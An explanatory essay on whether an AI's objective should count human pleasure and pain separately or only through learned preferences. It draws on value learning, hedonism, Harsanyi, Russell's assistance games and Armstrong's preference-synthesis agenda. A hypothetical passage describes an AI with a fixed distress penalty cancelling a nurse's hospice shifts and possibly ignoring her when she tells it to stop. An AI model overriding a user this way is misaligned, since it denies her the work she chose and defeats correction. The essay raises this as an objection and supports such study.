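# Should an AI's objective count human pleasure and pain separately, or only as part of human preferences?

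## What the question is and the terms it uses

An AI system that serves people needs some account of what is good for them. Two simple candidates are getting what they want and feeling well, but a person can have one without the other. Suppose a woman who has been depressed for years has an AI system running her household. When she turns visitors away, the system cancels the visits, and when she declines treatment, it stops suggesting any. Nobody overrules her, and she is unhappy all the time. The system is doing its job perfectly if that job is to carry out her choices, but badly if the job includes keeping her from misery. The dispute is over whether such a system should count her unhappiness in its own right, or only so far as she would prefer to be rid of it.

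### Objectives and value learning

An AI's *objective* is a function that scores outcomes, and the AI tries to make that score as high as possible. Writers on AI also call it a utility function or a value function, although in reinforcement learning (training by reward) "value function" means a prediction of future reward. Programmers could in principle write an objective by hand. But Taylor and colleagues (2016) point out that naive attempts usually turn out, on inspection, to reward behaviour nobody intended, and they cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that human values are very hard to pin down. One response to this difficulty is *value learning*, in which the AI infers its objective from evidence about people.

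Someone still has to decide what the AI should infer. A system that watched the depressed woman for a year could use the same recordings to estimate which options she tends to pick and how she feels from hour to hour. An AI that tried to give her the options she tends to pick would treat her quite differently from one that tried to make her feel as good as possible.

Most work so far has focused on preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the usual approach as treating preferences as a target, which the system infers from behaviour or feedback and then optimises. Developers of language models do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rank a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the sort they rank higher. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) calls this a decision to substitute preferences for values. In *Beyond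 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues named the wider approach "preferentist". It assumes, among other things, that preferences adequately represent human values.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) disputes that assumption because preferences mix values with other signals. The woman might have cancelled her visits out of a considered love of solitude, exhaustion, or a false belief that her friends find her tiresome, and a record of her choices would be the same in each case. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) add that preference-based training does not favor any value system over another, and that the preferences it learns from need not match any fuller idea of a flourishing life. Their team includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so people at the companies that build these systems are considering the question.

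### Preferences, pleasure and pain

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. Researchers identify preferences in different ways, and the results can conflict. A *revealed* preference is inferred from a person's choices. If a woman with depression turns visitors away, an observer would infer that she prefers to be alone. A *stated* preference is what a person says she prefers, and the same woman might say she wishes she saw more people. An *idealised* preference is what she would want if she were informed and thinking clearly, which, given her depression, may differ from anything she now says or does.

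Ellis and Huang compared revealed preferences with stated ones in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026). They had 267 adults in the United States choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 saw a subject's 13 choices, another saw the written instructions, and each predicted what the subject would pick in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. As few as two past choices worked as well as the instructions. About a quarter of the subjects conveyed their preferences better in writing, but when subjects had to pick which copy should act for them, they identified the better one no more reliably than chance. The gap in accuracy is small, and the task covers only gambles for money. Because the predictions were tested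 against further choices, the experiment can show which source better predicts choice, but it doesn't measure whether people felt better for getting what they chose.

*Pleasure and pain*, in this debate, cover every experience that feels good or bad to the person who has it. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, in an encyclopedia article, *Hedonism* (2013), counts among the pleasures those of solving a problem, helping a friend and being proud, alongside those of chocolate and sex. The unpleasant side is just as wide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry names boredom, dread, grief, shame and nausea among dozens of states that a hedonist may want to include, each of them because, and so far as, it is unpleasant. The depressed woman therefore counts as being in pain even if nothing in her body hurts. (Philosophers disagree about whether all these states share a common feel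 or only a common attitude on the part of the person who has them.)

A *hedonic term* is a part of the AI's objective that scores a person's pleasure and pain directly, whatever that person prefers.

### Three theories of well-being

The choice of objective rests on an older question about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups.

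Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad in itself. On this view, money, health and friendship are good only for what they do to people's experience. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that the value of a pleasure depended on its intensity and duration, whatever its source. John Stuart Mill added quality, and ranked intellectual pleasures above sensory ones. Hedonism about well-being is different from the psychological claim that people only ever pursue their own pleasure. Heathwood thinks that claim has clear counterexamples, since people want their children to be happy, or their team to win, for its own sake. Hedonism also does not imply that people should chase pleasure, since some people enjoy life most when they aim at something else. The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an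 imaginary device that would give its user any experience while the user floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires or preferences are satisfied. In the technical sense the philosopher Daniel Hausman uses in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a preference is satisfied when things are the way the person wanted them, even if that person feels no satisfaction. If a mother wants above all that her son be alive and well, and he is, her desire is satisfied even if she has been misled into believing he is dead and is in agony. An unqualified desire theory implies that she is better off, in that respect, than if he had died and she had never found out. The theory easily explains why people refuse the experience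 machine, but it has more trouble with someone whose strongest desire is to count blades of grass and who gets no joy from it. Many desire theorists answer such cases by counting only the desires that a better informed or more rational version of the person would have. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood is sceptical of how often they do this. He calls ideal desires "the deus ex machina" of the literature and notes that even a fully informed person could coherently change their mind about what they want for its own sake.

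On an objective-list theory, several different things are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and health, and most also include happiness. An AI working from a list that includes happiness would have a hedonic term as one entry among several. A difficulty for the theory is Heathwood's example of someone who has all the listed goods but takes no interest in any of them. It is hard to believe that these goods do that person much good. Laukkonen and colleagues draw on an account of flourishing that looks rather like an objective list, with physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships on it. However, they want users and communities to decide which of these an AI should promote, because they see a risk of paternalism in a system that defines the good life on people's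 behalf.

None of these theories alone determines what an AI should maximise. A hedonist might still have the AI follow people's preferences, reasoning that people generally know what makes them happy and that a machine would be worse at guessing their feelings. A desire theorist might have it watch people's moods closely for clues about their desires.

### Two meanings of utility

Much of the literature uses the word "utility", which has had two meanings. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls them *experienced utility* and *decision utility*. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels, which is what Bentham meant. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which is what modern economists mean. Economists dropped the older meaning because they thought that nobody could measure experience and that nobody needed to, since rational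 people who want pleasant experiences will choose them.

Kahneman and colleagues answered with the case of a patient whose amnesia is so severe that he can't remember breakfast. He owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters. His decision utilities for the two are therefore equal, but his experienced utilities differ greatly. An AI that learned only from his choices would have no reason to throw the faulty toaster away. The case is extreme and depends on ignorance. The man would surely choose the safe toaster if he knew about the shock, so his idealised preference agrees with his experience. The depressed woman's case is harder to explain this way, because she knows how she feels. Kahneman and colleagues did not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain govern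 all human action, and they meant their measure for situations where a separate value judgment has already established that experience is relevant.

A further confusion comes from the mathematics of decision theory. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences between gambles have a numerical representation if they are consistent in certain ways. The person must be able to rank any two gambles, the rankings must not run in circles, no outcome may be infinitely better or worse than another, and mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison must never reverse it. There is then a function *u* such that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The expected utility of a gamble that gives outcome *x*₁ with probability *p*₁, *x*₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on is

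*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

Suppose someone prefers a week at the sea to a week at a lake, and the lake to staying at home. Suppose also that she is indifferent between the lake for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home. If home scores 0 and the sea scores 1, the lake must score 0.7. Home could also score −50 and the sea 150, in which case the lake scores 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × (−50) = 90. Both sets of scores describe the same preferences. If *u* is one such set, then *a*·*u* + *b* is another for any *a* greater than zero. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, so the −50 doesn't mean that a week at home is unpleasant. Only the ratios of differences between scores are fixed by her preferences. On every scale that describes them, the step from home to the lake is 0.7 of the step from home to the sea.

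Even that ratio records only which risks she would take for the sea, whatever her reasons, and not how much pleasure she expects. She may have promised to scatter her brother's ashes there and expect to hate every minute of it. The economist John Quiggin, in *Expected utility* (2002), notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the numerical form of their function had any normative significance, and that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing it with the older notion of utility. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, concludes that sharing decision utility among people means sharing power, not welfare.

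Experience seems to have a natural zero. Kahneman and colleagues compare it with felt temperature, where the neutral point is "neither hot nor cold". What produces the neutral feeling varies with the circumstances, but they hold that the feeling itself is constant, so pleasure and distress can be measured from it in opposite directions. A designer who wants to add a preference score to a pleasure score is therefore adding two different kinds of number, and needs a *normalisation*, a rule for putting them on a common scale.

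### How the question arose for AI

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at the University of Oxford, raised the question in a 2019 LessWrong post, "Very different, very adequate outcomes". He imagined an AI that maximises a weighted sum of satisfied preferences and pleasure, and argued that a wide range of weights would give acceptable results. One commenter replied that hedonism only approximates some of a person's preferences, and that an AI needs no special term for it.

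Another commenter asked how people could see the satisfaction of their preferences as a disaster and still call them their preferences. Armstrong replied that the post was about a rather naive notion of preference, on which anything a person chooses or agrees to is fine, and mentioned forms of depression in which someone is miserable but unwilling to change. So part of the disagreement is probably about the word "preference". If it means actual choices, an AI that satisfies preferences can clearly leave people miserable. If it means everything a person cares about on reflection, it usually already includes the wish to feel better. The case for counting pleasure and pain separately then depends on people whose reflective preferences leave out that wish or give it too little weight.

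The role pleasure would have also matters. An AI could treat it as a weighted term, so that enough pleasure could make up for a frustrated preference and enough misery could outweigh a satisfied one. Designers could instead have the AI satisfy preferences as far as it can without letting the person fall below a minimum level of feeling, above which extra pleasure would not count. Pleasure could also serve as evidence of preferences, as when a grimace at dinner suggests that the diner would rather not have the dish again. Finally, it could be one of the things people care about, like their children, work and promises, with exactly the importance they give it.

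Only the weighted term and the minimum are hedonic terms. To see why, suppose that the depressed woman has thought the matter through with full information and still does not mind being miserable. Suppose also that her preferences stay fixed and the AI knows them completely. The AI then no longer needs her feelings as evidence of what she prefers, and she has no preference for relief from misery. An AI with a weighted term or a minimum would still have a reason to try to make her feel better.

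## The view that pleasure belongs inside preferences

Suppose the depressed woman does want to feel better, and wants it about as much as she wants to keep her job. An AI that knew this would already have a reason to help her feel better. If its designers added a separate score for her mood, her mood would count for more than she thinks it should. On the view that pleasure belongs inside preferences, they have no good reason to do that, because her pleasure and pain, like her job, should count exactly as much as she cares about them.

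### Why a separate term can only do worse

The commenter told Armstrong that an AI needs no special term for hedonism, because an AI that maximises anything except a person's preferences must do worse, though perhaps not much worse. The argument has four assumptions. U_p here is the score an outcome gets for satisfying a person's preferences.

1. U_p is complete: it covers everything the person cares about, including their own pleasure and pain, at the weight the person gives each thing.
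2. The AI has learned U_p correctly.
3. The AI could bring about the same outcomes whichever objective its designers gave it.
4. One outcome is better than another, for the purpose of designing the AI, if the person ranks it higher.

If the designers add a bonus for pleasure and it changes the AI's choice, the person can't gain from the change. Without the bonus, the AI already picks an outcome with the highest available U_p, so a different outcome can at best tie with it. The same holds for gambles, with expected U_p in place of U_p, if the person's preferences are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The argument applies equally to a bonus for beauty or national income.

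A man visits his father in a care home every Sunday. His father no longer recognises him, and he always comes home feeling low. He has thought about this and would still rather go than spend the afternoon at the cinema. An AI that plans his weekends by his preferences alone (U_p) keeps his Sundays free for the visits. If its objective adds a large enough bonus for pleasure, it suggests films instead, because it counts his low mood twice, once in his own ranking and again in the bonus. His Sunday is then more pleasant, but he wanted it less than the visit. How much he loses depends on the size of the bonus.

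The conclusion follows almost trivially, so the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that U_p is complete and that the AI has learned it correctly. A hedonist would reject an earlier step, that the man's ranking settles which Sunday is better for him. The AI could also learn U_p incorrectly. An AI that treated every chess move as rational would conclude that the loser wanted to lose, and one that learned only from the depressed woman's cancelled visits might conclude that she likes being alone and has no view about her mood. In her case, a bonus for pleasure could bring the AI closer to what she wants.

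Someone who puts pleasure inside preferences can accept all of this. The bonus would correct a known fault in the AI's learning, and designers should shrink it as the learning improves. It would not support the idea that a person's pleasure matters beyond her own concern for it. Whether the learning will ever be good enough to make the bonus unnecessary is an open empirical question, and the optimality argument does not help answer it.

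### Who decides that pain is worth it

Parents lose sleep for years caring for sick children, and some novelists hate nearly every hour they spend writing. They know how hard it will be and do it anyway. If an AI's objective includes a fixed penalty for their suffering, someone at a company, rather than the parent or novelist, has decided how much suffering the child or the book is worth.

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi called the principle behind this complaint *preference autonomy*. He wrote that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". This was his main reason for defending a version of utilitarianism in which each person's utility comes from that person's preferences rather than from pleasure and pain, as it did for Bentham.

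Part of his case against hedonism is weak. He argued that hedonism depends on an outdated psychology, since someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, and someone working on a problem mainly wants to solve it. These examples are evidence against the claim that people only ever pursue their own pleasure, but a hedonist about well-being need not make that claim.

Harsanyi has a stronger argument against the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who wanted to maximise mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved in friendship or the appreciation of art. Harsanyi asked how anyone could prove that people should live for such states if they don't already. Designers who put a hedonic term into an AI should be able to answer a similar question from their users. The political theorist Álvaro de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, grants that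 preference autonomy has had immense influence on welfare economics, but calls it a disturbing way to judge someone's quality of life.

Preference autonomy doesn't require giving people whatever they ask for. Harsanyi distinguished *manifest* preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotions, from *true* preferences, which a person would have with full information, careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Only true preferences count. Severe depression is hardly a state suited to rational choice, so an AI that followed Harsanyi might well keep suggesting treatment to a severely depressed woman who declines it, on the grounds that she would want it if she were thinking clearly.

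It is less clear how deep the correction should go. Suppose Jones wants to fly to Chicago only to see his friend Brown, who has moved to Los Angeles without telling him. The AI shouldn't book the flight. A harder case is a woman who longs for success as an artist because, as a child, she misjudged what would please her parents. She now wants it for its own sake, and learning about the mistake might or might not end the desire. If the AI corrects only mistakes about means, it has to accept whatever people ultimately want, which could include a settled indifference to their own misery. If it also corrects ultimate desires with questionable origins, it may override desires that people have built their lives around.

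Harsanyi did override some true preferences. He excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his sum, even when fully informed people would still have them. He did this to avoid helping one person hurt another, and he made no similar exception to protect people from themselves.

Designers could try to avoid the charge of paternalism by letting each user set the weight on pleasure, but that setting would reflect how much the user cares about feeling good compared with everything else, which is already part of U_p. They could instead keep the pleasure term so small that it only decided between options the user ranks almost equally. But a system that scores only how people feel and what they choose could hardly tell the depressed woman from the miserable novelist, since both suffer a great deal and choose to carry on. A term too small to interfere with the novelist would probably be too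 small to help the woman. Harsanyi can at least separate them, because the novelist would still have the same preference after thinking clearly and the woman might not.

Some of what people want lies outside their experience. R. M. Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, imagines a well-informed, clear-headed man who wants above all that his children should not starve after his death. Hare thought that breaking a promise made to a dying man harms that man's interests, even though he will never know. An AI acting as his executor would have no pleasure or pain of his to count, so the more weight its designers shifted from preferences to feelings, the less weight it would give to the promise.

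### Preferences as a machine's only objective

Russell bases a proposal for AI on much the same principle. In *Human Compatible* (2019), which he summarises in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he recommends that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as far as possible. The machine should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

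In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses "preferences" very broadly, to mean preferences among lotteries over complete futures. A complete future includes how everybody in it feels at every moment, so a person who ranks complete futures has already taken a position on pleasure and pain. U_p is therefore complete more or less by definition. But it is also very hard to learn, because nobody has ever compared two complete futures, and people's preferences change as they live. He asks whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average of the two.

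The AI's uncertainty about human preferences matters as much as the preferences themselves. Russell and his collaborators study this uncertainty with *assistance games*. In the simplest one, a robot has to maximise a payoff function that only the human knows. The robot assigns a probability to each function the human might have, and revises the probabilities as it watches what she does. Such a robot never expects to do worse by letting the human switch it off. If she knows what she wants and reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot was about to do something she would dislike. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell contends that this uncertainty, and the resulting need to look to people for guidance, will keep AI systems safe.

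A fixed term for pleasure and pain fits badly into this design. The robot would be certain that pleasure counts and how much, and nothing a human did could teach it otherwise. Suppose it cancels a nurse's shifts at a hospice to spare her distress, and she tells it to stop. If its only objective is to satisfy her preferences, it learns that it made a mistake. With a large fixed penalty on distress, it would also learn that she wants to work the shifts, but it may still decide to cancel them, and even to ignore her.

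Russell's approach allows a milder option, in which designers start the robot with a strong presumption that people want to avoid suffering, including people who have never said so. The depressed woman would benefit from this, and the nurse could overturn the presumption by telling the robot what she wants. The presumption would achieve much of what people want from a hedonic term without giving designers the final say. It would not help someone who convinces the robot that they really don't mind being miserable.

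### Values other than happiness

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can value many things for their own sake, and that happiness is only one of them. His essay describes an exchange with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them, which seemed to surprise Stock.

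Yudkowsky argues that people can value things for reasons other than enjoyment, even if they enjoy getting them. He is responding to the usual objection that the enjoyment must be what they were after. If he takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he values the pain relief. But relief may not be his only reason, or even the main one, since he may have wanted to get on with the writing. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that ever counts in anyone's decisions, which is a much stronger claim than that it usually counts.

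He concedes that everything he can think of that he values involves people and their experiences at some point. He would see no value, for example, in a screensaver that drew beautiful pictures in a locked room where nobody ever saw them. He concludes that full value requires both a real discovery and somebody to enjoy it. He also cares whether people reached a good situation by their own efforts or because somebody else arranged it, even if they could never tell the difference.

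If a scientist and a pill-taker feel equally joyful, an AI that adds a score for pleasure to a score for preferences would give them equal credit on the pleasure score. Yudkowsky would give the scientist's joy much more credit, because it is about something that happened. A preference ranking can easily express this difference, since it compares whole situations, but a separate sum for feelings can't. It also isn't obvious why happiness alone should get its own term if it is one value on a list with art, love, freedom and friendship.

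The strength of this argument depends on whether a person's values determine what is good for them. A hedonist who commented on the essay replied that Yudkowsky could coherently refuse the pill, because that is how his psychology works, and still be better off taking it. Nozick's experience machine raises the same disagreement. Yudkowsky has good evidence about what he wants, which is enough if Harsanyi is right that a person's own preferences determine their good, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks people can be wrong about their own good even when they are thinking clearly.

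### How Armstrong would build it

Armstrong, who proposed adding a hedonic term, also developed one of the more detailed plans for an AI without such a term. He published the plan as a research agenda in 2019 and explained it in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He gave it a little over a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI.

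Armstrong starts from *partial preferences*, which he locates in people's mental models rather than their behaviour. Someone planning a trip to the cinema has a small mental model of the film, themselves and a friend who may or may not come, and labels the version with the friend as better. The model leaves out almost everything else in the universe, so an AI can't infer from it what the person would want in general. Another example is "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Each partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, and its weight is how strongly the person feels about it.

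The AI would collect partial preferences by asking a person questions, or by working out how they would answer. Armstrong wants the questions kept short and ordinary, because a long or strange conversation can create new preferences. The AI then has to connect the contents of the person's mental model to things in the world, so that it can tell what the person means by "rich" or "friend". Next it groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cover all possible situations. For example, a fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become a general aversion to pain, violence and theft. Finally, it puts the groups on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up to get the person's utility function.

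Armstrong treats pleasure as one of the things people have preferences about, listing being satisfied with life alongside being an honourable friend. He handles mistaken beliefs similarly to Harsanyi. Suppose a woman wants to date a particular man because she thinks it would make her happy and respected. The AI takes "being happy" and "being respected" as her preferences, and if she is deluded about what life with him would be like, it steers her away from him.

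In this case, an AI with no hedonic term still gives happiness considerable weight and pushes hard for it. On Armstrong's account, this is legitimate because happiness and respect were her reasons for wanting the relationship. If she loved the man and wanted to be with him whether or not it made her happy, the AI would have to record that preference instead and leave the two of them alone. Real people often couldn't say which of these is true of them, so a lot depends on how well the AI infers their reasons.

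People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have, such as wishing to be more generous. In Armstrong's scheme, these raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. The depressed woman may wish that she wanted company, and that wish would strengthen any faint desire for company she still has. But meta-preferences can also work against pleasure. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins and has various partial preferences about where they should go. One of its meta-preferences is that only preferences about the bins should matter, and this eliminates its weaker preferences about the conveyor belt. A person's strong ascetic ideals could eliminate a mild liking for comfort in the same way.

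The toy model also shows what happens when preferences have gaps. The robot prefers that eggs not move along the belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. Armstrong's procedure needs a number for that comparison, so it gives the two groups the same average score. As a result, some places on the belt get a positive score, which Armstrong finds odd. Human preferences have many such gaps, so an AI built this way would depend heavily on its designers' judgment, even without a hedonic term. Leaving that term out therefore removes only one of the ways the AI could overrule people.

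Counting pleasure as part of preferences still leaves the problem of defining it, because an AI that satisfies a preference for pleasure has to recognise pleasure, just as an AI that scores it directly does. One reader of the agenda wanted there to be positive conscious experiences in the world, but had no idea how to extend this to all possible situations, because nobody can tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is enjoying itself. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't yet solve this problem.

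Another reader doubted that such an AI's answer could be correct or incorrect. On this reader's view, people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only relative to some model of them, so once designers have chosen a model and a learning procedure, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against. Armstrong preferred to say that people lack *consistent* preferences and that the AI should look for a good approximation. Both views weaken the optimality argument, because "correctly learned" no longer picks out a single U_p. A range of them would be acceptable, and some would give pleasure more weight than others.

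Armstrong responds to this looseness by keeping as many of a person's preferences as possible, even if the result is untidy. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he warned that it is easy to make preferences consistent by making them very simple, and that the danger of losing something valuable outweighs any gain in elegance. He gave the example of an AI that knew only that people dislike pain. It might abolish close relationships because they often hurt. Most people also have preferences that rule out total loneliness, and an AI that kept those would avoid this mistake.

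### If preferences are not basic

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, such as a desire to avoid pain, a judgment that a film is artistic enough to be worth seeing, or a decision to pursue a certain career. Everything so far has assumed that the preferences already exist for an AI to find. A bare preference might reflect a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgment, and it doesn't show why one option came first. An AI that knew only how people rank their options would have little idea how to extend those rankings to new cases in ways that people would endorse.

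They also doubt that a person's reasons can always be combined into a single score. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. No single score can then represent their view, so U_p, as the optimality argument defines it, doesn't exist for that person.

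This undermines the main argument against a hedonic term, but it doesn't support adding pleasure to preferences at a fixed weight. Doing so assumes even more commensurability, because the weight is an exchange rate between a person's feelings and everything else they care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also treat the desire to avoid pain as one of several reasons, with no special standing. They propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their roles, such as the role of an assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Those people could agree that a good assistant should watch for misery, or that it should not intrude.

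The dispute over whether to count pain separately also arises within the proposed model of how people decide. In this model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then acts. Every view would include an option's painfulness in the evaluation step. The views disagree about the weighing step, and about whether the person or the AI's designers should decide how much the pain counts.

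## The view that pleasure and pain need a term of their own

If an AI only satisfies preferences, the nurse's distress at the hospice counts only as much as her preferences give it weight. People who want a separate term for pleasure and pain object to this for different reasons. Some make the moral case that misery is bad whatever the miserable person thinks of it, so an AI that knew her preferences perfectly would still be missing something. Others make a protective case. They accept preferences as the standard, but they expect an AI to make mistakes in learning them and would use people's feelings as a check. Better learning would weaken only the protective case.

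### Bentham and Sidgwick

Bentham held that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, "or else the words good and evil have no meaning". According to Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, he shared roughly the following argument with Mill and the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick:

1. The only thing worth wanting for its own sake is that people's lives go well.
2. A person's life goes well to the extent that the person is happy.
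3. Being happy is a matter of feeling pleasure and not feeling pain.
4. So nothing but pleasure is worth wanting for its own sake.

Harsanyi could accept the first step and reject the second, because he thought welfare consists in getting what one prefers. Sumner suspects that the classical utilitarians cared mainly about people's lives going well, and brought in pleasure only because they thought a good life consisted of it. If so, their case for a hedonic term is no stronger than their case for the middle two steps, and Bentham hardly argued for the second step.

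Sidgwick argued for hedonism by first limiting the candidates for the ultimate good to things that include states of consciousness, and then comparing happiness with rivals such as knowledge and the enjoyment of freedom. He thought that people who reflect calmly can justify valuing these rivals only by the happiness those things bring. But Yudkowsky also reflected, and he still wanted real discoveries rather than a pill that would give him the same feeling. So Sidgwick's test seems to lead only some people to hedonism.

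Sidgwick also disagreed with Bentham about what pleasure is. Bentham thought that all pleasures share a feeling of pleasantness that nobody can analyse further. Sidgwick couldn't find such a common feeling, and defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it at least implicitly regards as desirable. On his definition, a hedonic term would score a kind of preference, the person's attitude to an experience while it lasts. That attitude can still differ from the person's overall ranking, as when the nurse finds her distress undesirable but prefers the shift that causes it.

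### Rawlette's argument from experience

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that people can simply observe that pleasure is good. She imagines a scientist listing all the qualities of human experience. After writing down the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist has two qualities left, and can describe one only as good or positive and the other only as bad or negative.

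Rawlette then argues that creatures that had never felt pleasure or pain might still pursue some things and avoid others, but would have no concept of something being worth pursuing for its own sake. People get that concept from feeling pleasure and pain. She concludes that "pleasant" and "intrinsically good" mean the same thing, which makes pleasure good by definition. Her argument also covers other people's pain, because her description of a pain's badness includes nothing about who should stop it.

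The standard objection, from Moore, is that if "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasure is pleasant, yet the first question doesn't seem pointless. Rawlette replies that "good" in such questions often means good all things considered. She accepts that a torturer's pleasure is intrinsically good, but thinks the harm done by a taste for torture far outweighs it. In her view, nobody could sensibly say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way.

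That sentence may sound odd only because everyone thinks pleasure is at least somewhat good. If "pleasant" and "intrinsically good" meant the same thing, it would be just as odd to say that knowledge is intrinsically good even when nobody enjoys it. Many people disagree with that claim about knowledge, but they have no trouble understanding it.

Other critics doubt that experience shows pain to be bad in itself. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard points out that pain is less horrible for someone who can stop fighting it, which is why it helps to lie down. Rawlette answers that pain usually has two parts, a bodily sensation and a feeling of badness, and that lying down may reduce the second. Patients on morphine sometimes report the sensation without the badness. Rawlette doesn't think the badness is just a tendency to avoid the sensation, since people can pull away from a harmful stimulus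 by reflex without feeling any pain.

She also describes the work of Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could no longer feel their hands and feet. The sensors warned patients when they were injuring themselves, but the patients carried on. Brand's team then built a version that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel, and patients preferred to switch it off. Rawlette concludes that a warning has to be both felt and motivating. The patients' behaviour shows that pain motivates people, at least to end the pain, but it doesn't show whether pain is bad because of how it feels or because people want it to stop.

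In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006), Brian Tomasik draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar patients. People with pain asymbolia feel pain without finding it unpleasant. Their pain doesn't seem very bad to Tomasik, which suggests to him that a wish for pain to stop, perhaps one never put into words, is an important part of what makes pain bad. But these patients seem to lack both the feeling of badness and the wish, so their cases can't easily settle which of the two matters.

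The case for a hedonic term requires only that pleasure and pain matter to some degree in themselves, and most objective-list theorists would agree that they do. Rawlette tries to prove much more, and her full theory counts against a weighted sum, because it holds that satisfied preferences have no intrinsic value and deserve no term of their own. She does defend rights and promises as a means to happiness, because people can't predict consequences well and plan better when others leave their projects alone. But she would allow exceptions when it was overwhelmingly clear that violating a right or breaking a promise would do much more good, and a powerful AI might think this was clear fairly often.

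Other defences of hedonism reach more cautious conclusions. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* presents an argument that introspection reliably leads people to believe that pleasure is good, and that no other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs, so pleasure is probably the only good thing. The argument depends mostly on the claim about other processes. Anyone who accepts that claim has to give up many other moral beliefs, including Hare's conviction that a promise to a dying man still matters after his death. Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, defends an especially strict theory, on which a person's welfare is the sum of their pleasures minus the sum of their pains. Nelson grants that many philosophers find hedonism untenable, and hopes to show that it does as well as its rivals, so that its simplicity can decide in its favour.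 Simplicity is a weak reason for an AI to overrule someone, even if it may be a fair way to choose between theories that are otherwise equal.

### When an AI learns the wrong preferences

A separate term for pleasure and pain can be defended as a way to protect people, without settling what is ultimately good. In *Very different, very adequate outcomes*, Armstrong warns that an AI that cared only about preferences could leave people always miserable while following their preferences fully. Their only protection would be that their preferences include pleasure, and he thinks this might fail in some circumstances. He describes the kind of depression in which people are miserable but unwilling to change as a self-sustaining equilibrium.

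Suppose an AI suggests that the depressed woman go for a walk with her sister. She feels too low and says no, so the AI records that she prefers to stay in and makes fewer suggestions. After a month of staying in, her mood is no better, and she refuses the next walk too. The second refusal makes the AI more confident that it understands her. These inferences are reasonable for a system that learns only from choices, but more refusals will never correct them. An AI with a hedonic term would also estimate how she feels, and that estimate would stay low throughout.

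A separate score for pleasure and pain helps because it fails for different reasons than a score based on preferences. Depression can distort a person's choices without making her feel any better, so her mood can still show the AI that something is wrong. The separate score would help much less if she hid her mood from the AI, or if whatever distorted her choices also changed her feelings.

Adaptive preferences often do involve both. The political theorist Jon Elster's main example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only preferences count, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he no longer wants them. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox changes his mind without noticing, and only because the grapes are out of reach.

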